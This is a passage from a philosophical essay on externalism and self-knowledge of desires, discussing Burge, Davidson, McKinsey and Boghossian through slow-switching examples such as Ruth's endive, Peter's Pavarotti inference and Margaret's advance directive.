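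Burge's mechanism doesn't work as well for wants. "I want endive" isn't self-verifying, because Ruth could judge that she wants endive when she doesn't. Her judgment does contain the thought of having endive, so she can't be wrong about which leaf she is thinking of when she makes it. But the want she reports may have existed before the judgment, and Burge's mechanism doesn't guarantee that the want and the report use the same concept. If her British concept has replaced her American one, they have to match, since she has only one concept. If she has both, it seems possible for her to want the pale leaf from her grandmother's salad and report this want using her concept of the curly one. Gibbons's account, on which a belief about a desire takes its content from the desire, would rule this out. But that account is a claim about what causes such beliefs and could be false, whereas the containment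 Burge relies on is a matter of logic.

### Sunburn

In a 1987 essay reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), Donald Davidson defended a similar view by comparing thoughts to sunburn. Skin counts as sunburned only if the sun burned it. Two people's skin could be physically identical, but only one of them would be sunburned if something else had burned the other. Yet sunburn is a condition of the skin. In the same way, Davidson argues, a thought can be in someone's head even though we identify it partly by its relation to things outside.

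This doesn't yet explain how people know their own thoughts. A doctor who could examine only the skin, and knew nothing of its history, couldn't tell whether it was sunburned. If Adam is like the doctor, he can't tell whether he is thinking about water or twater. Davidson replies that this comparison wrongly treats the mind as a theatre where a person watches thoughts pass across a stage. If people knew their thoughts by observing objects in the mind, it would always be possible for them to be wrong, since an observer can miss features of an object. Davidson thinks there are no such objects, and that having a belief or a wish doesn't involve looking at anything.

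Davidson's own explanation starts from the claim that, in the most basic cases, a person's words get their meaning from the things that regularly cause the person to apply them. Someone trying to interpret Ruth has to work out what she means by "endive" from scattered evidence, and may get it wrong. Ruth can't be wrong in that way, because whatever she regularly applies the word to is what she means by it. She may misidentify a particular leaf, but she can't misapply her own word most of the time.

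McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, objects that Davidson defends too little. If Adam knows only that some episode is going on inside him, and not its content, then for all he knows it could be indigestion. This is a fair criticism of the point about skin, which concerns only where thoughts are located, but it is less fair to Davidson's account of meaning, which tries to explain how people know the content of what they say.

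Other philosophers use sunburn to argue against compatibilism, and Macdonald (2006) describes their reasoning in *Self-Knowledge and Inner Space*. Someone can know that an animal is a tiger without knowing what makes it one, but nobody can know that a person is sunburned without knowing that the sun burned them. If a thought's relation to water is part of what it is to have that thought, as the sun's role is part of what it is to be sunburned, then Adam would have to know about the relation. Burge and Davidson can answer that this argument again treats Adam as classifying a thought by examining it. The doctor has to decide whether to call a burn "sunburn", but Adam makes no such decision about his thought, because his judgment takes its content from the thought itself.

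### Whether people have a right to these judgments

A judgment can be certain to be true without being knowledge. Someone who believes a difficult theorem on a hunch doesn't know that it's true, even though it couldn't be false. So Burge also has to explain what justifies people in making judgments about their own thoughts.

Burge gave his explanation in 1996, in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge*. An entitlement, in his sense, is a right to hold a belief that doesn't depend on having reasons for it. The person may not even be able to understand what gives them that right. Small children are entitled to trust their eyes, though they couldn't explain why vision is trustworthy. Burge argues that people are entitled to judgments about their own attitudes because critical reasoning requires them. In critical reasoning, people evaluate their reasons as reasons, which they can do only if they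 can judge what their reasons are.

Suppose Ruth wonders whether her wish for endive is worth a trip across town. To weigh it against the rain and the bus fare, she has to judge that she has the wish. Burge argues that if she had no right to that judgment, reviewing her reasons couldn't make her decision more reasonable. But such reviews clearly can, so she must have the right. Unlike the containment mechanism, this argument applies directly to wants. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge used it to extend his account to judgments that aren't self-verifying.

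Burge adds that these judgments about one's own attitudes are immune to what he calls brute error, which is error that doesn't come from carelessness, irrationality or a malfunction in the person. Trick lighting, for example, can cause a brute error in someone whose eyes and mind are working perfectly. If Ruth could report a want for the pale leaf using her concept of the curly one, this would look like a brute error, since all she did was move to Britain. Burge would have to deny that it can happen or find some malfunction to explain it.

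Christopher Peacocke objected that Burge may have the explanation backwards. It seems more natural to say that people can use these judgments in critical reasoning because they are already entitled to them. Larkin's *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* raises a similar worry about the simplest version of the argument. If critical reasoning is reasonable and depends on these judgments, then people are entitled to them. But that entitlement could have another source, such as the reliability of the process that produces the judgments.

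Larkin therefore reads Burge as holding that people are entitled to whatever beliefs they need to reason critically, and argues that this would entitle them to too much. Suppose someone judges that she believes there is a table in front of her, and her reasoning works only if this judgment is true. The judgment is true only if she has the belief about the table, so her reasoning requires that belief too, and she would be entitled to it without looking. Burge could answer that critical reasoning requires judgments about one's own attitudes in general, but not any beliefs about tables. Larkin's argument moves from what one piece of reasoning requires to what being a critical reasoner requires.

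Other philosophers explain the right differently. Some, including Gibbons, think it is enough that the judgments are perfectly reliable. Peacocke emphasises that the person uses the same concepts in the report as in the thought. Goldberg and Parent have suggested that a self-verifying judgment counts as knowledge if the person is aware, when making it, that it verifies itself. An externalist can therefore accept Burge's mechanism without accepting his account of critical reasoning.

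### Knowing one content and comparing two

Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens argued in 1994 that the switching argument confuses knowing the content of a thought with the comparative knowledge that Ruth lacks. Adam can't tell by reflection whether the thought he expresses with "water is wet" has the same content as his twin's, but he may still know what he is thinking.

An incompatibilist needs a principle to show that someone who lacks the ability also lacks the knowledge. Falvey and Owens consider one that resembles Robert Nozick's idea that knowledge tracks the truth. On this principle, someone doesn't know something if their justification is such that they would still have believed it had a relevant alternative been true. The principle gives the right result for counterfeit coins. A shopkeeper who can't recognise fakes would still have believed that a coin was a dime if it had been counterfeit,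 so when there are fakes around, he doesn't know that it is a dime.

Self-verifying judgments pass this test. If Adam had been thinking about twater, he would have used his twater concept in the judgment too, so he would have correctly judged that he was thinking about twater, not water. His judgment changes with his thought, unlike the shopkeeper's belief, which stays the same when the coin changes. Gibbons's comparison with decoy ducks leads to a similar result.

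Compatibilists generally give up comparative knowledge, but this may not weaken their position much. Owens argued that there are independent reasons to doubt that people have it, and Jackman agrees that knowing a content doesn't seem to require it. Ordinary introspection was never supposed to reveal whether one's words match someone else's in meaning.

They give up more in the case of wants. Suppose Ruth has kept both concepts and plans two dinners. She wants endive for her grandmother's salad on Friday and endive for a British friend's recipe on Saturday. These wants have different contents, and she needs two different leaves. But she can't tell this by reflection, so she writes "endive" once on her shopping list and buys enough of the curly kind for both dinners. Even if she knows each want in Falvey and Owens's sense, she doesn't know that one purchase can't fulfil both. People often have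 to decide whether one thing will satisfy several wants, and they need comparative knowledge to do so.

### Whether such judgments count as knowledge

Boghossian had already objected that Burge's judgments are too easy to count as knowledge. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, he says that knowing an ordinary fact about the world is a "cognitive achievement", because a person has to observe it or infer it from what they have observed. A few judgments, such as "I am here now", are exceptions, because they are true whenever anyone thinks them and nobody needs evidence for them. Boghossian argues that people's knowledge of their own minds is not like this, because it varies. People can pay more or less attention to their thoughts, adults are better than children at describing them, and people overlook some of their attitudes and get others wrong. We can explain these differences if people gather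 evidence about their minds, sometimes well and sometimes badly, but they are hard to explain if this knowledge rests on no evidence.

This is a good objection to treating Burge's mechanism as a complete account of self-knowledge, but he didn't intend it as one, and the objection doesn't show that self-verifying judgments aren't knowledge. The lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) question the step from "based on no evidence" to "complete and free of error", and ask where ordinary a priori knowledge would fit. In mathematics, for example, people prove theorems without observing anything, but they still make mistakes, and some are better at it than others.

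Boghossian accepts that even one case of such knowledge would undermine the incompatibilist's argument. He denies that Burge has found one, mainly because of what the traveller can know later, when he tries to remember his thought.

Before defending Burge against Goldberg, Brueckner raised a different problem. It relies on closure, the principle that if someone knows one thing, and knows that a second follows from it, they can know the second too. Suppose Adam knows by reflection alone that he is thinking that water is wet. It seems to follow that he isn't thinking that twater is wet instead, so he should be able to know this by reflection too. But once he takes the possibility of a switch seriously, he can't be confident of it without investigating. So he didn't know by reflection alone that he was thinking that water is wet.

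The usual answer, from Warfield, is that people who have never switched can ignore the possibility of twater. This doesn't help someone who has switched, but it might help that closure applies only if the person knows that the conclusion follows from the premise. To know this, Adam would have to recognise that thinking about water is different from thinking about twater, and compatibilists already accept that he lacks this comparative knowledge. If he has only one of the concepts, he can't formulate the conclusion. If someone tells him that he has both, he may work out that he is thinking about one and not the other, but he still won't know which. He is then in the same position as Ruth in Goldberg's argument, so closure adds little to the case against Burge.

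Parent argues that even if these judgments are knowledge, they aren't the knowledge that was in dispute. At best, Burge shows that Adam can know that he is thinking that "water is wet", whereas the switching argument was about whether he knows what he is thinking. Similarly, a lost walker who judges "I am here now" is certain to be right, but the judgment doesn't help him find the way home.

Parent makes this knowledge relative to a purpose, and also points out that Adam can know that his thought is about water without knowing that water exists. This helps compatibilists because it means that people can know what they are thinking about without identifying a sample of it.

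### What Adam could deduce from wanting water

Suppose the compatibilists are right, and Adam can know from the armchair that he wants water. McKinsey argues that he could then know too much. McKinsey's main example is a thought, but he includes desire among the attitudes that the argument covers. Let E be whatever fact about Adam's surroundings externalists think his wanting water depends on. For Adam's want, McKinsey's argument concerns three claims:

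1. Adam can know without empirical investigation that he wants water.
2. Adam's wanting water depends on E.
3. Nobody can know E without empirical investigation.

Whether these claims conflict depends on what "depends on" means. Adam couldn't have existed without his mother, so in one sense everything he wants depends on her having existed. This metaphysical dependence is harmless. Adam can know that he wants water without being able to deduce anything about his mother, because reflecting on wanting water doesn't reveal that human beings need mothers. McKinsey thinks Burge's defence works only if externalists have this kind of dependence in mind.

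But then, McKinsey argues, externalism would be trivial. Every state Adam is in, including his headaches, would depend on the outside world just because he had a mother. McKinsey thinks externalists must mean that the link is conceptual, so that E can be deduced from the fact that Adam wants water, together with truths that anyone could know by reflection. If so, the three claims can't all be true, since Adam could deduce E without investigating the world.

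McKinsey argues that once Adam knows what he wants, he could deduce E, and that this is already absurd. He doesn't claim that Adam would have to know E first, and he agrees with Burge that this would be a bad argument, since people know many things without knowing everything that follows from them.

The argument is no weaker for wants, even though people can be wrong about whether they want something. Even if Adam doesn't really want water, he is thinking about water when he judges that he does, and on the view McKinsey is attacking, nobody could think about water unless E were true. All Adam needs to start the deduction is the judgment "I am thinking about having water", and Burge's mechanism makes that starting point more secure because it makes the judgment self-verifying.

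### Whether the link to the environment is empirical

A point Brueckner made in 1992 supports the reply that reflection can't reveal what wanting water depends on. The Twin Earth story assumes only that contact with water is enough to give someone the concept of water, and that contact with XYZ isn't. It doesn't follow that contact with water is the only way to get the concept.

Brueckner also answered the charge of triviality. Adam's mother is necessary for all his states, but the existence of water might be necessary specifically for his thoughts about water. This would make externalism a substantive claim even if the dependence is only metaphysical. People need evidence to discover many metaphysical connections. For example, nobody could have worked out by reflection that if water is wet, H2O is wet.

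Incompatibilists responded by making E easier to deduce. Jessica Brown and Boghossian suggested that E might be the claim that either water exists or there is a community whose members have the concept of water. This allows for people who learn about water only from others, but not for Burge's solitary thinker, who gets the concept by theorising about H2O. Adam knows that he has no theories about chemistry, though, so he could rule out being such a thinker and deduce that there is either water or such a community. That is still too much to learn without investigating the world.

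This response is vulnerable because it needs a complete list of the ways someone could acquire the concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compatibilists object that nobody has shown the list to be complete.

Larkin adds that Adam would also have to know that his concept of water depends on the environment. To know that, he would need to know what his environment is like.

Wanting can also involve a concept of something that doesn't exist, as when people have wanted to find unicorns. Boghossian imagines a Dry Earth, where what looks like water is always a hologram. Its inhabitants say "I want water" just as Adam does, but their word refers to nothing. If externalists can explain what these people want, then saying "I want water" and meaning something by it doesn't show that water exists. Boghossian doubts that they can. He thinks an empty concept has to be made up of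 descriptions, as the concept of a unicorn is the concept of a horse with a horn, whereas the ordinary concept of water isn't. It would be strange if the structure of a person's concept depended on whether water existed. Ludlow accepted this consequence, though he found it uncomfortable, and others deny that two people who are alike inside must have concepts with the same structure.

### Whether the deduction could give Adam a reason

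Martin Davies and Crispin Wright developed the reply that accepts both of Adam's premises, that he wants water and that wanting water requires water to exist, but denies that he could learn from them that water exists.

A valid argument doesn't always give someone a new reason to believe its conclusion. Suppose someone sees that a thermometer reads 20 degrees and concludes that the room is at 20 degrees. They then conclude that the thermometer is accurate, since its reading matches the temperature. The reasoning is valid, but it can't give them their first reason to trust the thermometer, because they already trusted it when they used it to judge the temperature. Philosophers call this a failure of transmission, because the person's justification for the premises doesn't carry over to the conclusion.

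Davies argues that Adam's deduction fails in this way. If wanting water requires water to exist, then so does judging that one wants water, since the judgment uses the same concept. So if Adam seriously doubted that water existed, he would also have to doubt that he wanted water. He can't accept both premises while remaining undecided about the conclusion, so the deduction can't settle for him whether water exists.

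Wright's version compares introspection with perception. People are normally justified in trusting their eyes without first ruling out illusions, and they lose this justification only if they get a specific reason for doubt. Wright thinks the same is true of their judgments about what they are thinking. Adam may take it for granted that he isn't on Dry Earth, but he can't then claim to have proved it.

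Critics reply that this gives McKinsey most of what he wanted. If Adam's knowledge of what he wants presupposes that water exists, and people can learn that only by investigating, it is hard to see how he can know what he wants without investigating. Wright answers that Adam has a default justification, not based on evidence, for believing that water exists. Brown, Sarah Sawyer and Brueckner objected that Adam would then be justified in believing something about the outside world without investigating, which was supposed to be absurd. Wright can say that this justification is too weak to prove anything and disappears as soon as there is a real reason for doubt. Davies can stay neutral about whether Adam has this justification, since his argument requires only that Adam presupposes the conclusion.

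Whether this is good enough depends on what was absurd. It would be absurd for Adam to settle a serious doubt about whether water exists by noticing that he was thirsty for some, and Davies and Wright can explain why he couldn't. It is much less absurd that he may take it for granted that water exists until he has a reason not to, as everyone does when they turn on a tap.

Mark Rowlands goes further and gives up the claim that Adam can know his thought by reflection alone, but says Adam can still know that if E is true, he is thinking that water is wet. A similar conditional about Adam's want would separate what he can know by reflection from what he has to learn from the world. But people ordinarily claim more than this when they say what they want, since they don't add "provided my surroundings are as I think they are".

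### Which kind of access is at risk

Even if McKinsey is right, Byrne's distinction implies that only Adam's peculiar access is at risk. Adam would have to rely partly on ordinary knowledge that there is water around him, which his neighbours have too. But he would still notice his thirst before anyone else does, and nearly everybody knows the extra fact he needs.

McKinsey's argument therefore doesn't refute privileged access, but externalism may still threaten it. Macdonald describes an observer who knows the relevant science and knows that a certain thinker hasn't been moved to Twin Earth. The observer seems better placed than the thinker to know that the thinker's thoughts are about tigers and not some similar-looking animal. Similarly, a chemist who knew that Adam had never left Earth would be better placed than Adam to know whether he wanted water or twater, though she might have to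 ask him whether he was thirsty.

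## Remembering earlier wants and reasoning from them after a switch

In 1988 Burge allowed that a traveller who learned about the switches might be unable to say whether yesterday's thought was about water or twater. He set this aside as a complicated question about memory. Boghossian thought it showed that Burge was wrong. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, he asks how someone who forgets nothing could know today what he is thinking but not know it tomorrow.

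This matters more for wants than for passing thoughts, because people act on wants they formed earlier. They shop from last week's list, and some leave instructions for a time when they can no longer speak for themselves.

### The memory argument

Suppose that on her last evening in Ohio, Ruth wants endive with her dinner and takes herself to know this. Twenty years later, in Britain, she thinks back to that evening. Ludlow put Boghossian's argument into numbered steps, which for Ruth would be:

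1. If Ruth has forgotten nothing, she still knows everything she knew that evening.
2. Ruth has forgotten nothing.
3. She doesn't now know that what she wanted that evening was the pale leaf.
4. So she didn't know it that evening either.

Boghossian regards the first step as a platitude about memory. He stipulates the second, and thinks this is fair because he sees no reason why contents that depend on the environment would be easy to know but hard to remember. The third is supposed to follow from the switch. To find out which leaf she wanted, Ruth would have to find out where she was living at the time and how long she had been there.

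Boghossian aimed his argument at Burge's self-verifying judgments. It also applies to judgments about wants, which aren't self-verifying, because it doesn't depend on how Ruth knew what she wanted. It applies whether her knowledge came from a reliable cause, as Gibbons thinks, or from an entitlement, as Burge later argued.

### Losing knowledge without forgetting

Brueckner replied that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with the painted barns. A driver who knows there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when she enters an area full of painted barn fronts, even though she still believes it and is right. Moving to Britain could make Ruth lose knowledge in the same way, by making the curly leaf a relevant alternative.

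Bernecker's *Self-Knowledge and the Bounds of Authenticity* (2009) gives a more general reason to separate remembering from knowing. Misleading evidence can destroy a person's justification for an old belief even though they still remember what they believed.

Brueckner's reply works well for Ruth, who had never moved before that evening, but less well for Boghossian's own traveller, who had already been back and forth several times. If unnoticed switches take away knowledge, the traveller lacked it on the earlier day too. But then the argument about relevant alternatives shows that he lacked it, and the premises about memory add nothing.

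Brueckner also suggested that the traveller has forgotten something after all, because if a new concept replaces the old one, Ruth can no longer think of the pale leaf as she used to. Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, disagrees. If a botched brain operation wiped out much of what a patient knew, we wouldn't say that she had merely forgotten it. Forgetting is one kind of memory failure, and losing a concept by moving seems to be another.

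This distinction is also a problem for Boghossian's argument. If "forgetting" covers only ordinary lapses, Ruth may have forgotten nothing and still have lost some knowledge, so the first step is false. If it covers every way memory can fail, the first step is more plausible, but Boghossian can't stipulate that she has forgotten nothing, because the switch may have made her memory fail. Nagasawa (2005), in *Externalism and the memory argument*, likewise concludes that the argument equivocates on "forgetting".

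### Memories that change with the place of recall

Ludlow defended externalism by arguing that a memory's content depends on where the person is when they recall it, not where they were when the event took place. On this view, when Ruth thinks in Britain about her last evening in Ohio, her memory is that she wanted the curly leaf. She hasn't forgotten anything in the ordinary sense, but she can no longer access what she knew in Ohio.

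Michael Tye supported this view with an example. After many years on Twin Earth, a man says that water is all he drinks now, but that he used to drink water with gin in it. He seems to be talking about one liquid throughout, and the liquid he drinks now is XYZ, so his memory must be about XYZ too. Jane Heal replied that the argument works equally well in reverse. The liquid he remembers was H2O, so if he is talking about one liquid throughout, his remark about the present must be about H2O. Tye and Heal both recognised that the example depends on when a word changes its meaning, and Heal questioned whether the change is as clear-cut as the switching story suggests.

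The obvious objection to Ludlow is that his view makes Ruth's memory false, since she didn't want the curly leaf that evening. Ludlow came to accept this, but said such memories are still useful. Someone who learned on Earth that people can drown in water will "remember" on Twin Earth that they can drown in twater, and will be safer for it. Kraay agrees that this answers Boghossian, but finds it unacceptable because it implies that nobody who had lost the old concept could remember what they used to think.

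The appeal to usefulness is also weaker for wants. The memory about drowning is useful because twater is as dangerous as water. A memory of a want is useful only if the new thing has whatever made the old one worth wanting. If Ruth asked for endive because the pale leaf agreed with her stomach, a memory of having wanted the curly leaf could lead her to eat it and become ill.

Bernecker defended a view like Ludlow's in 1998, arguing that memory's function is to provide information about the past in terms that suit the present. Both he and Ludlow have since given it up. But in *A Defense of Presentist Externalism* (2016), de Sá Pereira argues that only an externalism on which recall fixes a memory's content can answer both the memory argument and Boghossian's later argument about fallacies.

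### Memories that keep their old content

Burge himself thinks Ruth does know, in Britain, what she wanted in Ohio. He holds that a memory normally keeps the content of the thought it came from, because the two are causally linked. He also said in 1998 that he had never supposed switching destroys the old concept. Having a concept is an ability, and people don't usually lose an ability by moving, especially if they still have a use for it. So when Ruth remembers that evening, she uses her American concept and correctly remembers wanting the pale leaf.

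Even with this knowledge, she couldn't say which leaf she had wanted if someone showed her both. Burge can reply that she lacks only comparative knowledge, which he never claimed people have.

Ludlow objects that externalists can't appeal to memories of this kind, because the new environment should determine the contents of all a person's current thoughts. Kraay answers that this begs the question, since Burge never accepted that the present environment determines every content. An externalist can say that Ruth's thought about the leaf in front of her depends on her surroundings in Britain, while her memory depends on her earlier surroundings in Ohio.

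Kraay sides with Burge because Burge's view, unlike Ludlow's, lets people keep their memories. He therefore thinks the memory argument fails at its third step. But he adds that this protects very little self-knowledge, since Burge's self-verifying judgments cover only a small part of what people know about their minds.

### What psychology could add

Kraay points out that Burge and Ludlow both made empirical claims about memory without scientific evidence. In *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, Richardson makes a similar complaint about the whole debate. He proposes a reply to the memory argument that draws on basic memory science and could replace the replies philosophers developed without it.

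People rarely retrieve a memory intact. Bernecker quotes the psychologist Susan Engel, who says that they usually put it together when they need it, from pieces stored separately, and that it is normal to add, change and leave out details. If knowing a past attitude required an exact copy of its content, people would hardly ever know their past attitudes.

Bernecker therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that what someone now says they thought must follow from what they actually thought. Someone who once believed that John F. Kennedy was assassinated, and now remembers only having believed that he died of unnatural causes, still knows something about their earlier belief. On this account, memory may lose information but can't add any. Ruth could know that she had wanted a salad leaf that evening, but not that she had wanted the curly leaf, since this doesn't follow from her having wanted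 the pale one. Bernecker also requires her to get the general kind of attitude right, so she can't know that she disliked something if she wanted it.

Wants need a stricter requirement than this, because people don't want everything that would have to be true for their wants to be fulfilled. If someone wants a dentist to fill their cavity, that can't happen unless they have a cavity, but it would be wrong to report that they wanted to have one.

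The reconstructive picture of memory may also make Burge's view harder to defend. Philosophers called simulationists hold that remembering an event doesn't require a preserved causal link to the original experience. *Reference and Representational Formats in Episodic Memory* (2026) points out that they then have to explain why a memory is about one event and not another of the same type. They would also have to explain why Ruth's memory is about the pale leaf, because they can't appeal to the causal link that Burge relies on.

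But how people produce memories may be a separate question from what those memories are about. In *(In defence of) preservationism and the previous awareness condition*, Openshaw suggests that simulationists describe the process of remembering, while those who insist on a causal link explain what a memory refers to. If so, Ruth could reconstruct her last evening in Ohio from scattered pieces and still be remembering the pale leaf, because that was the leaf she encountered there.

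### An invalid inference that looks valid

If Burge is right that people keep their old concepts, they may end up using both in the same piece of reasoning. Boghossian developed this objection in 1992. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning*, an opera fan called Peter once saw the tenor Luciano Pavarotti swim in Lake Taupo, in New Zealand. Without noticing, he then moves to Twin Earth, where he listens to Pavarotti's double for years. One day he reasons:

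1. Pavarotti has swum in Lake Taupo.
2. Yesterday I heard Pavarotti sing.
3. So yesterday I heard someone sing who has swum in Lake Taupo.

The first premise comes from Peter's memory of the man on Earth, and the second is about the man on Twin Earth. Both are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "Pavarotti" refers to a different man in each. Peter has made the same kind of mistake as someone who argues that a river bank must be a good place to keep money. Unlike that person, Peter can't discover his mistake, however carefully he goes over his reasoning.

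Stephen Schiffer and Burge both denied that Peter's reasoning is invalid. On their view, the name refers to the same man throughout, much as "he" refers back to someone the speaker has already mentioned. If that man is the one Peter remembers, the second premise is false, because Peter heard a different singer yesterday. If he is the singer on Twin Earth, the first premise is false, because that singer never swam in the lake. Either way, Peter has reasoned correctly from a false premise. According to Kraay, Burge says that someone who reasons like this has misidentified what they remember rather than made a mistake in reasoning.

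This is a plausible account of Peter's case, because he deliberately connects a man he remembers with a man he has just heard. Boghossian answered that there may be other arguments that only look valid, where the fault doesn't lie in a name. Parent offers a different defence, on which the name does change its reference but Peter tacitly assumes that both uses pick out the same man. That assumption is false but not irrational. Boghossian, in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, objects that someone in Peter's position can't deliberately think that twater is water, since he doesn't know that he has two concepts to connect. If the thought occurred to him, he would take it for the triviality that water is water.

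Other externalists accept that such reasoning is invalid. Elsewhere, de Sá Pereira says that the switched reasoner is blind to the reasoning he is performing. Jackman (2015) instead argues, in *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on the context in which someone interprets them. We might say that Peter's memory is about the singer on Twin Earth when we are explaining why he greets that singer as an old favourite, but that it is about the man on Earth when we are explaining how he came to have it. Boghossian thinks such views are circular, because interpreting someone itself involves having thoughts with content.

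### Choosing the wrong leaf

The same thing can happen when someone decides what to do. Suppose Ruth has kept both concepts and is standing in a British greengrocer's, thinking about her grandmother's salad. She reasons:

1. I want the endive I loved as a child.
2. This is endive.
3. So I will take this.

In the first line she means the pale leaf, because she is remembering Ohio. In the second she is talking about the curly leaf in front of her, and what she says is true in British English. She goes home with a leaf that doesn't fulfil her want.

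Ruth's decision relies on a deduction but isn't one itself, since she could have wanted endive, seen some, and sensibly left it on the shelf because it cost too much. She assumes that endive would fulfil her want, sees that this is endive, and concludes that this would fulfil it. If the word "endive" changes its content partway through, that conclusion doesn't follow.

Burge's reply works even better for Ruth than for Peter. She wants a leaf that she remembers, so she needs to know whether this leaf is the same kind. If we read her second line as "This is that kind of leaf", her reasoning is valid but she has misidentified the leaf. On Ludlow's view, her reasoning is also valid, but she is wrong about her childhood, since she now seems to remember loving the curly leaf.

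The reply is less natural if Ruth wrote "endive" on a shopping list that morning, while she was thinking of her grandmother. By the time she reaches the shop, she has stopped thinking about Ohio and just matches the word on her list to the word on the shelf. Nothing in her mind at that moment refers back to the leaf she remembered. The list expresses her earlier want, but she reads it as she would read any British sign.

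### Whether her preferences are inconsistent

A switch can also make a person's preferences look inconsistent when they aren't. Suppose that when Ruth thinks of her grandmother's salad, she would choose endive over spinach. After a disappointing dinner at a friend's house in Britain, she says that she would choose spinach over endive. She consistently prefers the pale leaf to spinach and spinach to the curly leaf. But because she calls both leaves "endive", she may think that she keeps changing her mind, and anyone who recorded her preferences under that word would wrongly find a contradiction.

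The opposite can happen when someone has two words for one thing. Boghossian imagines a boy, Paul, whose French nanny teaches him the word "chat" without showing him a cat. Paul believes that all chats have tails. He then meets his English cousins' Manx cat, which has no tail, and concludes that not all cats have tails. On the externalist view, these beliefs contradict each other. Suppose Paul also wants a chat for his birthday and wants never to own a cat. Nothing could fulfil both wants, but he can't discover this by thinking about them.

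### Irrational or only misinformed

Boghossian presents cases like these as a paradox in which three tempting claims can't all be true: that a rational person can avoid simple contradictions and fallacies by reflection alone, that Peter can't avoid them this way, and that Peter is perfectly rational.

Burge denies that Peter commits any fallacy, but Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria say that he is not rational. They say that being rational can depend on luck, as being moral can, and that Peter has been unlucky. Their view is consistent, but it makes the charge of irrationality much less useful as a criticism. If Ruth had stayed in Ohio, she could have reasoned in the same words without being irrational, and moving to Britain didn't make her any less careful.

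Mark Sainsbury and Tye deny that rationality requires people to avoid every simple fallacy. They compare Peter to someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs and that Rudolph is a reindeer, so Rudolph has four legs. The listener isn't told that the second "Rudolph" refers to a man, and reasonably assumes that the name refers to the same individual throughout. In the same way, they say, Peter reasonably treats his two uses of a word as uses of one concept, even if he has no beliefs about concepts.

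Boghossian replies with the example of an American pundit who said that he had been on welfare and food stamps and that nobody had helped him. The pundit also treated his thoughts as consistent, but he should have noticed that they weren't. Boghossian objects that anyone who says Peter's mistake was hidden and the pundit's wasn't is assuming the point in dispute, that a difference between two of a person's own concepts can be hidden from them.

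But an externalist who accepts the Twin Earth cases has an independent reason to think that such differences can be hidden. They can then use Boghossian's own distinction between lacking information and mishandling the information one has. The pundit could have found his mistake just by thinking about what he had said. Ruth could not find hers by thinking about endive, however long she tried, but she would correct it at once if someone told her how the British use the word. By this test, Ruth and Paul are both misinformed.

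But if Ruth is rational, rationality doesn't guarantee that a person can recognise a simple fallacy in their own thinking, or even that they know what their reasons are. In *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, Sorgiovanni (2015) argues that this is a particular problem for Burge, who thinks of reasons as rational relations between mental states. If a slow switch can hide those relations, it can hide a person's own reasons from them. If asked why she took the curly leaf, Ruth would say that she wanted endive, without realising that the want she had in mind gave her no reason to take it.

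These mistakes can also happen on Earth. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) gives the example of "billion", which has meant a thousand million to some speakers and a million million to others. Someone who moved between the two groups could equivocate without being any worse at logic.

### An instruction written years ago

The same problem arises for advance directives, in which people state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Suppose Margaret lives where doctors use "arthritis" only for a condition of the joints. She signs a directive that reads, "Use the strong drugs for my arthritis, and for nothing else." She then moves to the other community in Burge's example, where the word also covers various ailments outside the joints. Over the next thirty years she rereads the directive several times and leaves it unchanged. Eventually she develops dementia and a pain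 in her thigh that the local doctors call arthritis. They have to decide whether the directive calls for the strong drugs.

The same question could arise even if she had never moved, but only if medical usage changed so that the word covered different conditions. If doctors just learned more about the same condition, her instruction would still be about that condition.

On Burge's view of language, Margaret's directive was about her joints because she was deferring to the doctors around her when she wrote it. No theory of memory changes that, but the theories differ over what she was doing when she reread the directive and left it unchanged.

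If memories keep their old content, Margaret could recall signing the directive and correctly remember asking for the drugs only for her joints. If that was what she had in mind when she reread it, she was confirming the original instruction. But she could also have read it as she would read a letter from her local hospital, using the concept she had acquired there. She would then have been approving an instruction that covered her thigh. Asking whether she still agreed with the directive wouldn't have shown which instruction she was approving, because she would have said yes either way.

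If the content of her memories changes with where she recalls them, there is less doubt about what she approved, but her account of the past is unreliable. She would say, wrongly, that she had always meant the broader condition. Doctors who wanted to know what she originally asked for should trust the date and place on the document over her recollection. Her later approval would still be evidence of a newer want for the broader treatment, expressed in the same words.

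Brueckner's view gives doctors another reason to check the document's history. Margaret might remember her instruction correctly but no longer know what it was, because the move had given the word a second relevant meaning. Even if Boghossian's argument succeeded and she had never known what she wanted, the directive would still have content, and her doctors could carry it out. They would need to look up how people used the word where she signed it.

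A note added in the margin could make things harder. Suppose Margaret wrote, ten years after moving, "I still want the strong drugs for arthritis, as I always have." Heal's point about the man who drank gin applies here. The note treats her present and past wants as the same. We could conclude that this want covers her thigh if we start from the present, or that it doesn't if we start from the past.

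One of Goldberg's guidelines for interpreting a traveller's words may help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we should ask whether the speaker, if told about the switch, would reject the reading that fits their new surroundings. Someone could have told Margaret about the two uses of "arthritis" while she was still well, and asked whether she wanted the drugs for a pain in her thigh. If she had said no, we would have good reason to read the note as being about her joints. If she had said yes, she might always have meant the broader condition, or the question might have given her a new want. Her doctors would know what she wanted from then on, but not what she had wanted when she wrote the note.

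## Wanting something one only partly understands

Ruth and Margaret ran into trouble because they moved. Most people stay among speakers who use words as they do, but they still want things whose names they couldn't define correctly. For example, Burge's arthritis patient, whom Jackman calls Bert, wrongly thinks his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He might tell his doctor, "I want the arthritis in my thigh treated."

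If Bert means by "arthritis" what his doctor means, nothing could fulfil this want, because arthritis affects only joints. His false belief about his thigh is ordinary, but it is stranger to say that he wants a treatment that couldn't exist and knows that he wants it.

### Thinking with a concept one hasn't mastered

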